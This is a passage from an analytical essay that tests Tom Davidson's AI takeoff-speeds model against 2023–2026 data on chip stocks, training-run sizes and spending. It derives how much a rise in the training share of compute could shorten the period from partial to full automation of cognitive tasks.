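A wake-up should also be visible as a point where spending starts to grow faster. Two years of capital spending data are too few to show such a change, but data on Nvidia's AI chip sales go back further. Those sales leapt in 2023 and have grown by around 70% a year since. The four companies' planned increase of 80% is close to that rate. So the record looks like one large step in 2023 followed by fairly steady exponential growth, with no sign of a second acceleration in 2026.

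The strongest candidate for the wake-up year is 2023. The step came just after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. That timing fits a striking demonstration much better than a 6% threshold, because by Davidson's estimate AI could then automate less than 1% of tasks. Investors seem to have acted on what they expected AI to become, as they do in some models without a trigger.

The model doesn't match this record in two ways. Spending jumped and then grew steadily, whereas in the model it never jumps. A wake-up in 2023 is also inconsistent with the flat stretch that was supposed to begin in 2030. However, chip sales can't show whether the training share also jumped, because customers' use of AI needs chips too. Measuring the training share requires estimates of the largest training runs.

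### Separating money from better algorithms

An update of the Full Takeoff Model, posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2025, replaced Davidson's growth rates with newer estimates from Epoch AI. In these estimates, the effective compute used to train leading models grows about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original settings. This change alone moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The update then added the assumption that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the compute needed for full automation and brought the date forward to late 2028.

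The author calls the period between wake-up and full automation "crunch time" and expects it to begin between 2025 and 2028. In the central scenario, most of society wakes up in 2026.

But only part of the 12-fold growth comes from higher spending. The update estimates that spending grows roughly 2.6-fold a year and that algorithmic progress contributes a further factor of three. The remaining factor, about 1.5, is within the update's range for improvements in FLOP per dollar.

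| Component | Growth in one year | Instantaneous rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 2.6-fold | 96% |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.54-fold | 43% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 110% |
| Effective compute | 12-fold | 249% |

Algorithms contribute more than spending does. In Davidson's model, effective compute grew about 92% a year and algorithmic efficiency only 25%. The update's growth rate for effective compute is 157 percentage points higher, and algorithms account for 85 of those points. Davidson had deliberately assumed slower algorithmic progress than most measurements suggested. Correcting that assumption speeds up the forecast, but it isn't evidence either way on whether investors have woken up.

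Davidson's forecast implies that spending on the largest training run grows about 75% a year until 2030, compared with 97% a year after wake-up at the lower of his two rates for the training share. Measured spending growth, at 96% a year, almost exactly matches the 97% rate. This is limited evidence that wake-up has happened, because the two forecast rates are close together and the measured estimate is uncertain. The estimate is also an average over several years, so it could obscure a sudden shift or include growth from long before one.

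The update raised the growth rate of the training share but left the growth rate of worldwide chip spending unchanged, because the AI boom hadn't yet led to a meaningful increase in chip production. The simulation therefore treats all the extra spending as a shift of existing chips towards AI training. That assumption was reasonable at the start of 2025 but becomes less so as chip factories expand.

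The author also doubted that the spending announced by then was a full wake-up. That spending was hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly for AI chips, while Davidson had in mind trillions across the whole supply chain, from chip factories to AI companies.

### Governments in 2026

Governments were paying attention by 2026, but most of the money still came from companies. In November, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe planned seven large AI computing centres for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026). That is about a twentieth of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. She said Europe's wider goal of technological independence would cost at least €500 billion, which would be closer to the scale Davidson had in mind.

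The US government acted more as a gatekeeper than as an investor. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Such a system limits who can use a finished model. It doesn't directly limit training, but a developer unsure whether it can sell its next model has less reason to pay for a huge training run.

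In September, President Donald Trump agreed with Chinese President Xi Jinping to share information on the dangers of AI. Condon reports that Trump then told journalists the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there.

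## How far and how fast the share could rise

Investors or a government could get a much larger training run from existing chips only if developers aren't already using most of those chips for training. The room for growth is the factor by which the training share could rise before reaching its ceiling. With two orders of magnitude of room, a developer could in principle make the largest run 100 times bigger without any new chips. It is harder to estimate how quickly anyone could do this.

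### The 2022 estimate

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson uses the world's computing capacity, the ceiling on one run's share of it and the size of the largest run so far to calculate how much larger a training run could be. Lohn put the capacity at 2 × 10^28 FLOP a year counting only separate graphics chips, 4 × 10^28 with the graphics processors built into laptops and similar devices, and 2 × 10^29 with ordinary processors as well. The ceiling is 10% of a year's capacity, which equals 30% of the world's compute for four months, so the largest possible run was between 2 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^28 FLOP. That is 1,000 to 10,000 times the 2 × 10^24 FLOP that PaLM used, or three to four orders of magnitude more.

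The capacity figures are rough. Lohn spent about ten hours on them and estimated only the computing power of each year's chip production. Davidson then assumed the world's stock was twice one year's production. He thought the totals could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

Davidson expected the training share to rise 80-fold by 2030, which would use up almost two OOMs of this room and leave one or two. If AI could automate 20% of tasks before 2030, takeoff would begin with between one and three OOMs left.

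### The room at the end of 2025

Epoch AI now counts AI chips in much more detail. If chips take about three months to go from sale to operation, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent can perform 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI, so the yearly capacity was:

> 16 million × 1.979 × 10^15 = 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP per second
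>
> 3.2 × 10^22 × 31.6 million seconds = 10^30 FLOP per year

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 0.05% of the yearly capacity. A run at the 10% ceiling would be 200 times larger, so there were 2.3 OOMs of room.

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, this count covers only dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Leaving out ordinary processors matters less than it did in 2022, because the stock of AI chips has grown so much. Even if the total capacity of ordinary processors has quadrupled since 2022, to about 8 × 10^29 FLOP a year, adding it would less than triple the 2025 total.

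The number format matters about as much. Chips calculate faster when they use fewer bits per number, and an H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If developers train in 16-bit format, the same 16 million H100-equivalents can perform only 5 × 10^29 FLOP a year.

Chips in a training run also spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, assume that the chips achieve 40% of their top speed. Davidson's ceiling does not account for this because it is a percentage of what the chips could do at full speed. With 40% utilisation, 30% of the world's chips would deliver 4% of yearly capacity in four months. Reaching 10% in that time would take three quarters of the world's chips.

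The last choice is how long the run takes. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumes two to nine months. The table shows what 30% of the world's AI chips could have done at the end of 2025 under various assumptions.

| Assumptions | FLOP in the run | Compared with Grok 4 | Room in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, full speed, 4 months | 10^29 | 200 times | 2.3 |
| The same, but with only 12 million H100-equivalents running | 7.5 × 10^28 | 150 times | 2.2 |
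| 16-bit, full speed, 4 months | 5 × 10^28 | 100 times | 2.0 |
| 16-bit, 40% of full speed, 4 months | 2 × 10^28 | 40 times | 1.6 |
| 16-bit, 40% of full speed, 2 months | 10^28 | 20 times | 1.3 |
| 16-bit, 40% of full speed, 12 months | 6 × 10^28 | 120 times | 2.1 |

A modeller who assumes the ceiling is reached gets a run five times larger than one who allows for slower number formats and idle time.

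### Whether the room shrank as forecast

Only the full-speed rows are comparable with the 2022 estimate. Using those rows, the room for the share to grow fell from three orders of magnitude in mid-2022 to between 2.0 and 2.3 at the end of 2025. Davidson's forecast was about right up to that point. It put the training share at 0.09% at the start of 2026, and the measured share was 0.05% in 8-bit format or 0.1% in 16-bit.

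Davidson's forecast of the largest training run's share of the world's compute was right because two large errors cancelled out. Davidson's growth rates imply that by the start of 2026 the largest run would use about 10^26 FLOP and the world's graphics chips could perform about 10^29 FLOP a year. The largest run was actually five times bigger, and capacity was five to ten times bigger, even though Epoch AI's estimate of capacity leaves out graphics chips made for games.

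The room for the share to rise seems to have grown again in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, about 42 million H100-equivalents would be running by the end of 2026. In one quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google's TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, more computing power than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025.

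The largest known training run is still Grok 4. Its share of the larger stock of chips falls to between 0.02% and 0.04%, whereas Davidson's path reaches 0.16% by the start of 2027. That would leave room for the share to rise by 2.4 to 2.7 orders of magnitude, instead of the 1.8 he expected.

This conclusion assumes that no developer has completed a much larger run in secret. Developers publish little about training compute, and Epoch AI has had limited data on leading closed models since early 2025. If a developer has completed a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the share is 0.2% to 0.4%, and the room for it to grow has shrunk faster than forecast. A run of that size would also fit the earlier trend, in which the training compute of leading language models grew about fivefold a year.

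### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic, a leading developer, has now released some direct evidence. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) publishes the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models set new performance records, which Kaplan attributes to rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

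A training run of 10^26 FLOP is 0.01% of the world's 8-bit capacity at the end of 2025, the same share as PaLM's in 2022.

Anthropic had enough chips for much larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that it was using at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days at 40% utilisation in 16-bit format. Most of its compute must have gone to customers, experiments and other models.

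"Most" still allows some big exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27. Even that run's share would be only about 0.1%.

The published figures may also miss part of the compute behind a model. Developers increasingly use one model to produce training data for another, or train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation). Epoch AI warns in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* that regulators' counts often leave this compute out. If a developer counts only the small model's own training, a model listed at 10^26 FLOP could depend on a much larger run that is reported under another name or not at all. Nesov suspects Anthropic may have trained one of its Opus models partly this way.

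Other developers' runs don't add much to the total. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) compares notable AI models with the largest run of their time, using data from 2010 to 2024. The distribution is heavy-tailed, with a few models near the top and many far below. In a typical year, only three notable models used more than 10% of the largest run's compute.

These numbers give a rough upper limit for all final training runs together. Epoch AI's trend implies about 61 notable models with known training compute in 2025. If three of them were as large as the largest run and the other 58 each used a tenth as much, the total would be less than nine times the largest run, or under 1% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Merging existing training runs would therefore add little, and a much larger run would have to take most of its chips from serving customers, research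 and uses unrelated to language models.

The distribution also means that a company far enough behind can make its largest run ten times bigger without changing the training share.

### How fast the share has grown before

Davidson's main argument for a fast rise is that the share has risen fast before. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold. To isolate growth in the share, the *Takeoff speeds report* subtracts growth in FLOP per dollar and in spending on chips:

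> growth of the largest run: ln(300,000) / 6 years = 210% a year
>
> growth of the share: 210% − 30% − 30% = 150% a year

At 150%, the share grows tenfold every 18 months, so two orders of magnitude take about three years. However, both 30% figures are round guesses. The largest training runs of 2012 were also tiny, and using ten times as many chips is much easier for a developer who starts with ten than for one who starts with 100,000.

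The same subtraction with recent figures gives a much lower rate. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, an instantaneous rate of 161% a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, an instantaneous rate of 110%. The difference is 51% a year, close to the 55% that Davidson forecast for the 2020s. At that rate, a rise of two OOMs would take nine years. The two trends cover different periods, so the result is approximate.

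Much of that 51% may have come from longer runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year, an instantaneous rate of 34%. This leaves 17% a year for everything else, such as using a larger fraction of the world's chips in each run.

Training runs can't keep getting longer, because developers that wait can use better chips and algorithms. Beyond some length, they do better to start later than to start now and train for longer. Epoch AI estimates this limit from how fast hardware and algorithms improve and training budgets grow. On current trends, the longest runs would last a full year by around 2029 (90% interval: 2026 to 2036), and Epoch AI thinks longer runs are unlikely. Once runs reach that length, developers would have to take chips from other uses to keep the share rising.

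### Getting hold of existing chips

The market for AI compute already allows large, quick transfers. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 also covers part of xAI's second site, Colossus 2, and costs up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to large expansions with Amazon and Google and added the cloud company CoreWeave as a supplier. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion by the third quarter.

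A buyer of compute would need to deal with only a few owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. New chips can also be installed quickly. CoreWeave needed about three months to install hardware in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

While supply is growing this fast, a developer could even gain a large share without taking chips from anyone. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the chips at the end of the year were less than a year old. A developer that had bought half of that year's output would have owned a third of the world's AI compute, slightly more than Davidson's 30% ceiling. If the stock grew at only 22% a year, as Davidson assumed after wake-up, half of a year's output would be only about 10% of the stock. Fast growth in chip supply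 therefore makes it easier to raise the share quickly, but the Full Takeoff Model treats the two growth rates as separate inputs.

Governments could also try to get chips or cloud capacity with powers like those in the US Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. Berg and Ho point out that the US government used the act more than 100 times during the covid-19 pandemic, though they mainly discuss it as a way to get power equipment and electricity.

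However, Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest already has other uses. About half of Google's AI compute serves its cloud business, and in mid-2025 about half of Meta's chips ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Meta would lose advertising revenue if it used those chips for a training run instead.

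Cloud companies also have contracts with customers, so a buyer must wait for these to end or pay someone to give up their capacity. New deals take time to have their full effect. For example, the capacity in Anthropic's April agreements with Amazon and Google will arrive over several years. The large rise in rental prices in 2026 suggests there was little spare capacity even for buyers with plenty of money.

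Some of the chips are poorly suited to a large training run. H100-equivalents measure only how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform, not its memory or its connections to other chips. Epoch AI's total also combines chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which need different software. It includes Inferentia chips, which Amazon designed for inference. An American developer could hardly use Huawei chips in Chinese data centres.

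### One run across many data centres

A developer that obtains enough chips still has to make them work together. In a typical large training run, groups of chips process different batches of data and then combine their updates to the model before starting the next batch. This takes little time inside one building but longer between distant sites, where the connections are slower. The chips then sit idle during the exchange, unless the developer finds a way to train the model with less frequent exchanges.

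The table shows how large a four-month run could have been at the end of 2025. All rows except the first assume 16-bit format and 40% utilisation. The first row uses Lee's (2025) calculation, in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs each month. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

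| Chips used for four months | FLOP in the run | Compared with Grok 4 | Training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta, the largest data centre | 1.9 × 10^27 | 4 times | 0.4% |
| All of OpenAI's chips | 7 × 10^27 | 14 times | 1.4% |
| 30% of the world's AI chips | 2 × 10^28 | 40 times | 4% |
| All the world's AI chips | 6.7 × 10^28 | 130 times | 13% |

So a company could have quadrupled the largest known run without linking any sites. To go much further, it would have needed several.

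Bigger data centres won't raise this share much, because the world's total stock of compute is growing too. Lee expects another Microsoft site, Fairwater Wisconsin, to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. A four-month training run there could use about 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP, ten times as much as one at the Atlanta site. But Dean forecasts a world stock of 100 million H100-equivalents by then, and the run would use only 0.6% of their yearly 16-bit capacity, which is more than an order of magnitude below Davidson's ceiling.

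Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster of chips, so linking a few clusters is possible. But using 30% of the world's chips would have meant coordinating almost 5 million H100-equivalents, and the largest data centre known to Epoch AI has about 700,000. Davidson expected the engineering problems to be much harder than in the 2010s, and he didn't know how long they would take to solve. This was one reason he chose 110% growth after wake-up instead of the earlier 150%.

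The work before a huge run can also take months. Berg and Ho mention the smaller experiments and trial runs that developers use to find problems first. Each depends on the results of the one before, so they have to happen in order, and having ten times as many chips doesn't make them ten times faster. Berg and Ho suggest this sequential work is part of the reason GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than OpenAI had expected.

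### New chips and the wartime comparison

Davidson compares chip production after wake-up with munitions production in the Second World War. In most of the countries he looked at, munitions output grew at instantaneous rates of 20% to 45% a year. In the United States the rate reached 80%, though from a low starting point.

These figures are sometimes easy to misread as limits on the training share. They describe how quickly factories could make new things. A government at war has to manufacture each additional shell, but a developer can enlarge a training run with chips that have been working elsewhere for years. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses the munitions figures only to estimate how fast the worldwide supply of chips could grow:

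| Comparison | Growth rate | Range that Davidson took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the semiconductor industry | 6% to 18% | 5% to 20% |
| Revenue of TSMC | 14% to 29% | 15% to 30% |
| Wartime munitions | 20% to 45% | 20% to 30% |
| Time to build a chip factory (two to five years) | 14% to 35% | 10% to 25% |

He considered the industry's revenue the least informative because demand had limited it. The midpoints of the other three ranges are 22.5%, 25% and 17.5%. They average about 22%, which he used as the growth in worldwide spending on compute for the years after wake-up.

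Davidson chose a lower range than the one in the munitions data because chips are harder to make than munitions. During the war, governments could convert existing factories to make munitions, but nobody can convert a car factory to make the most advanced chips.

AI compute has nevertheless grown faster than wartime munitions did. A tripling in one year, as in 2025, is a rate of 110%. The 22% concerns spending on all chips, so this growth doesn't clearly refute it. Part of the growth in AI compute comes from better chips, and part comes from factories switching to AI chips from other products. Davidson already discounted the growth of the AI chip market for this switching in 2022. Once AI chips take up most of the advanced production lines, their growth should depend more on how quickly companies can build new lines.

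Other parts of the supply chain could slow production earlier. Besides an advanced processor, an AI chip needs fast memory and specialised packaging, which connects the processor and memory in one unit. Dean's forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents is based on such bottlenecks and implies growth of 2.25-fold a year from March 2025. Shortages of memory or packaging limit how many new chips a developer can buy, but not how many it can rent from existing data centres.

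Davidson also gives an example closer to reallocation, although he uses it for research spending. Between January and June 2020, the number of scientific papers about covid-19 grew by almost two orders of magnitude. Universities couldn't have trained that many new scientists in five months, so existing ones must have changed subject. He doubts that the newcomers contributed nearly as much as specialists. Chips taken from other uses could also contribute less if they are older or poorly connected.

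### What a national project could do

A national project would combine reallocation with new production. Berg and Ho estimate that the United States could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 if the government pooled the private sector's AI compute and spent as large a share of national output as it did on the Apollo programme. This would be about 500 times the largest run when they wrote in July 2025.

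Berg and Ho calculate the size of the project's run in two ways. The first uses NASA's peak share of US output, about 0.8%, which would be $244 billion a year today. Three years of that spending would pay for a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, assuming chips improve by 30% a year and run at 40% utilisation. The second extrapolates Nvidia's sales and gives the project most of the AI chips in the US, or about 27 million H100-equivalents. Berg and Ho convert this to 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. At 40% utilisation, I would put it closer to 1.8 × 10^29, which matches their headline figure.

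Even this project would stay below Davidson's ceiling. If Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 is right, the project would have 27% of the world's AI chips, and using them for 100 days at 40% utilisation would give a training share of about 3%.

The speed is also less extreme than the factor of 500 suggests. Growing 500-fold in two and a half years is an instantaneous rate of about 250% a year. In Dean's forecast, the world's stock of AI compute grows at 81% a year, so the share would grow at about 170%. That is faster than Davidson's central 110% and slightly faster than the 150% of 2012 to 2018, but far below the 450% Davidson thought conceivable.

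The first part of the rise could be a one-time jump. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the country's compute would alone give the largest project four to five times as much compute (0.6 to 0.7 orders of magnitude) and bring larger training runs forward by about a year. The government could order the pooling in a day, but moving software and customers would take longer.

Electricity would be a serious problem if the project put all its chips in one place. They would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho still think the government could supply enough power, since companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas power in 2027 and the government could give the project priority. Spreading the run over several sites would reduce the demand on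 any one local grid, but the connections between the chips would be slower.

Berg and Ho assume ample money and political support, and they leave out how the project's own demand would affect chip prices. They also warn that a national project might begin during a war, for example over Taiwan, where TSMC is based. A war there could cut off the supply of new chips just when the government most wanted them, and the project would depend largely on chips already in American data centres.

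## What a sudden shift does to the length of takeoff

How much time a sudden shift saves depends on the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Suppose developers make the largest training run ten times bigger by taking over existing chips. Takeoff could end almost immediately if AI needs only one more order of magnitude of effective compute to do all cognitive tasks, but most of takeoff still lies ahead if it needs eight more.

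### How wide the gap might be

Davidson's best guess is four OOMs, a factor of 10,000, but he finds anything from one to eight plausible.

The gap in effective FLOP between 20% and full automation can't be wider than the gap between existing AI and full automation. Davidson's central estimate for full automation is 10^36 effective FLOP, almost 12 orders of magnitude more than the largest training run of 2022. He also thought that a run of 10^27 would fall short of 20% automation, which lowers the limit to nine orders of magnitude.

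Experience with language models suggests a gap of about five OOMs. OpenAI's GPT-3 used roughly 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2, or 2.5 OOMs more. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size would take AI from being able to do 20% of language tasks to being able to do all of them. The gap could be wider if some jobs require AI to learn from results that take weeks to arrive. Training on month-long tasks instead of ten-second ones could take about five OOMs more compute.

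A comparison with human brains suggests a much smaller gap. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points, so a brain ten times larger would add about 110. That is the difference between an IQ of 45 and one of 155, which seems enough to go from performing few cognitive tasks to performing nearly all of them. An AI model ten times larger needs about 100 times more training compute, because it also needs more data, so the gap would be two OOMs. But AI's abilities are much more uneven than a person's, which weakens the comparison. For example, a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers but can do almost nothing else.

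The gap could also be small if companies wait until AI can do nearly all of a job because handing over only part of it is too much trouble. AI that could readily automate 20% of tasks would then already be close to being able to automate all of them.

None of this evidence measures the gap directly, and Davidson gives it little weight. His estimate also depends on how hard full automation is. His best guess for the gap falls to two or three OOMs if full automation takes only 10^30 effective FLOP, and rises to five or six if it takes 10^38 or more.

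### How much time the share can save

Let G be the gap and R the room the training share has left to grow when takeoff begins, both in OOMs. Let q be the rate at which the share rises and s the rate at which everything else (more chips, better chips and better algorithms) adds effective compute, both in OOMs a year. Davidson doesn't give a general formula for the length of takeoff, T, but one follows from these definitions if AI doesn't speed up its own development.

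While the share is rising, effective compute in the largest run grows at s + q. Takeoff lasts G/(s + q) years if it ends before the share reaches its ceiling.

If the share reaches its ceiling first, it contributes R OOMs in total. The other sources have to supply the remaining G − R, and they work at speed s from the first day to the last, so takeoff lasts (G − R)/s years. The speed q has dropped out. The longer of the two times is always the right one:

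> T = max((G − R)/s, G/(s + q))

Takeoff lasts G/s if the share stays flat and (G − R)/s if it jumps instantly. If the room R is at least as large as the gap G, the jump completes takeoff immediately. The table uses s = 0.4, from Davidson's simple estimate, and q = 0.5, which is one OOM every two years.

| Gap (OOMs) | Room (OOMs) | Flat share | Gradual rise | Instant jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
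| 4 | 1 | 10 years | 7.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 2 | 1 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 4 | 3 | 10 years | 4.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 2 | 5 years | 2.2 years | 0 years |

With one OOM of room, a jump in the share shortens takeoff no more than a two-year climb does. The jump puts AI ahead at first, but the gradual rise has caught up by the time takeoff ends. Unless the room exceeds q/(s + q) of the gap, which is 56% at these speeds, the length of takeoff depends on how much the share rises in total, not on how sharply.

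The next table varies the speed of the rise over the range that Davidson thought conceivable, with s still at 0.4.

| Time for the share to grow tenfold | Sharpness matters if the room exceeds | Takeoff with gap 4, room 3 | Takeoff with gap 2, room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 38% of the gap | 6.2 years | 3.1 years |
| 3 years | 45% | 5.5 years | 2.7 years |
| 2 years | 56% | 4.4 years | 2.2 years |
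| 6 months | 83% | 2.5 years | 0.8 years |

For a four-OOM gap, if the share has one OOM of room to grow, takeoff lasts 7.5 years at all four growth speeds. A modeller who expects that situation should put more effort into estimating the room than the speed.

If the share reaches its ceiling before takeoff ends, each OOM of room saves 1/s years, or 2.5 years when s is 0.4. Recent progress has been much faster than an s of 0.4 implies. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and in the 2025 update of the Full Takeoff Model, algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Together these give s = 0.95, so an OOM of room saves only about a year, shortening a four-OOM gap from 4.2 years to 3.1. Nobody knows whether such growth would continue through takeoff, but if it did, moving existing chips would shorten takeoff by less.

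### Room used up before takeoff begins

In the Full Takeoff Model, the share of compute devoted to AI starts rising at wake-up, when AI can automate 6% of tasks, but takeoff doesn't begin until AI can automate 20%. Increases in the share between those two points happen before takeoff, so they don't shorten it.

In the model's code, wake-up comes before the 20% level by a third of the gap, which is 1.3 OOMs when the gap is four OOMs. At 0.9 OOMs a year (s + q), reaching the 20% level takes a year and a half, during which the share rises by 0.7 OOMs. If the share had room to rise by one OOM at wake-up, it has only 0.3 OOMs left when takeoff begins.

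This table repeats the earlier calculation with the room measured at wake-up, when the gradual rise or the jump begins.

| Gap (OOMs) | Room at wake-up (OOMs) | Room left at 20% after a gradual rise | Takeoff with a gradual rise | Takeoff with a jump at wake-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.3 | 9.4 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 3.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 4 | 3 | 2.3 | 4.4 years | 5.8 years |
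| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |

In three of the four cases, takeoff is longer with a jump than with a gradual rise. The jump uses up the room while AI is still below 20%, so less is left for takeoff. It makes takeoff start earlier but doesn't delay full automation. With a four-OOM gap and three OOMs of room, full automation comes about 5.8 years after wake-up with a jump and 5.9 years with a gradual rise.

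Davidson's own simple estimate assumes a four-OOM gap and room for the share to grow by one OOM. That growth covers one OOM of the gap, and the other three take 7.5 years at 0.4 OOMs a year, which he rounds to eight. The estimate also assumes that wake-up has already happened but that the whole OOM of room is still available when takeoff begins. If developers had already used most of it, his estimate would be closer to nine or ten years.

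### What automation changes

All these times leave out AI's help with its own development. Davidson's estimates show how much that matters:

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, no automation | 8 years |
| Full model, no automation | 12 years |
| Full model with automation | 5 years |
| Median of simulations, with a typical gap of 3.3 OOMs | 4 years |
| The same, if AI research may be easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

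The full model is slower than the simple estimate at first because it includes more bottlenecks. Automation then shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. If AI does half the tasks in a research field, people can focus on the other half, which doubles the field's output. With many more AI copies than there were human workers, output could rise up to eightfold. So s grows during takeoff, slowly at first and then very fast.

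This makes the timing of the shift more important. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that s starts at 0.4 and doubles with every OOM of progress across a four-OOM gap. With one OOM of room at the start of takeoff, the times become:

| Path of the share | No automation | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10 years | 4.7 years |
| Gradual rise | 7.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Instant jump | 7.5 years | 2.2 years |

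The jump saves 2.5 years in both columns because it skips the first and slowest OOM. That is a quarter of takeoff without automation and more than half with it. With automation, the jump also makes takeoff seven months shorter than the gradual rise does, even though the room for the share to rise is only a quarter of the gap. The jump brings more capable AI sooner, which speeds up everything after it, so the gradual rise never fully catches up.

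Automation may still contribute far more than the share of compute devoted to AI does. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the same framework, gives a typical speed of 1.3 OOMs a year during takeoff. Algorithms provide 0.8 of this, cheaper compute 0.2 and higher spending 0.3, down from the 0.5 that spending contributed in the decade before. Spending grows more slowly once developers reach the limits of their budgets and the world's supply of chips.

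A larger training share also doesn't add chips for running the finished AI. Davidson usually expects there to be plenty. He calculates that if full automation takes 10^36 effective FLOP, the world could run about 10 trillion copies of such an AI by the time someone trains it. But if it takes much less, AI might learn to do every task before there are enough chips to replace every worker. The training share also has the most room to grow in those cases, so the most abrupt shifts could run into this shortage of chips.

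Developers could also speed up progress after full automation by moving more chips to AI research. If they doubled the compute used for research with each successive doubling of AI's output, each doubling could take a quarter as long as the one before, instead of half as long. Davidson doubts that this would happen after a long takeoff, because AI would already have been useful for research for years and he sees no reason why developers would have waited to move the chips.

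### When takeoff lasts less than a year

Davidson's 10,000 simulations give a wide range of takeoff lengths. The table shows these in years, for simulations that reach full automation by 2100. It also includes Davidson's personal estimates and a second set of simulations, in which full automation typically takes 10^31 effective FLOP instead of 10^36.

| Percentile | Main simulations | Easier AI | Davidson's own view |
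|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

Elsewhere in the same summary, Davidson gives 11 years for the 90th percentile of the main simulations.

Takeoff lasts less than a year in 10% to 20% of the main simulations. Davidson attributes these cases mostly to a small gap combined with a lot of room, and to AI that has already automated much of AI research when takeoff begins. The formula suggests that a small gap and a lot of room are rarely enough by themselves, since even a one-OOM gap takes 1.1 years to cross at the central speeds. Takeoff lasts less than a year only if the share rises unusually fast or automation shortens the crossing. For example, if the share rises by two OOMs a year, a two-OOM gap with two OOMs of room takes about ten months to cross.

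When the gap is small, there also tends to be a lot of room to increase the share of compute devoted to AI. If AI is easy to develop, the gap is probably small, and takeoff begins before developers have had time to use a large share of the world's chips. This helps explain why takeoff is faster in the simulations where AI is easier to develop.

Davidson also changed one input at a time to see which affect the length of takeoff most. The compute needed for full automation had the largest effect, followed by the gap. The growth rate of the share isn't among the seven inputs he lists, which fits the formula's result that the speed of the rise often makes no difference. But changing one input at a time can miss the effects of combinations, such as a small gap with a rapidly rising share, and these produce the shortest takeoffs.

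He gives a takeoff of less than a year about ten percentage points more probability than the simulations do, mostly because AI's capabilities could leap suddenly, crossing even a wide gap without a matching leap in compute. Otherwise, he expects takeoff to last about 30% longer than in the simulations, because companies need time to put AI to use and move workers to other tasks.

### Whether to use up the room early

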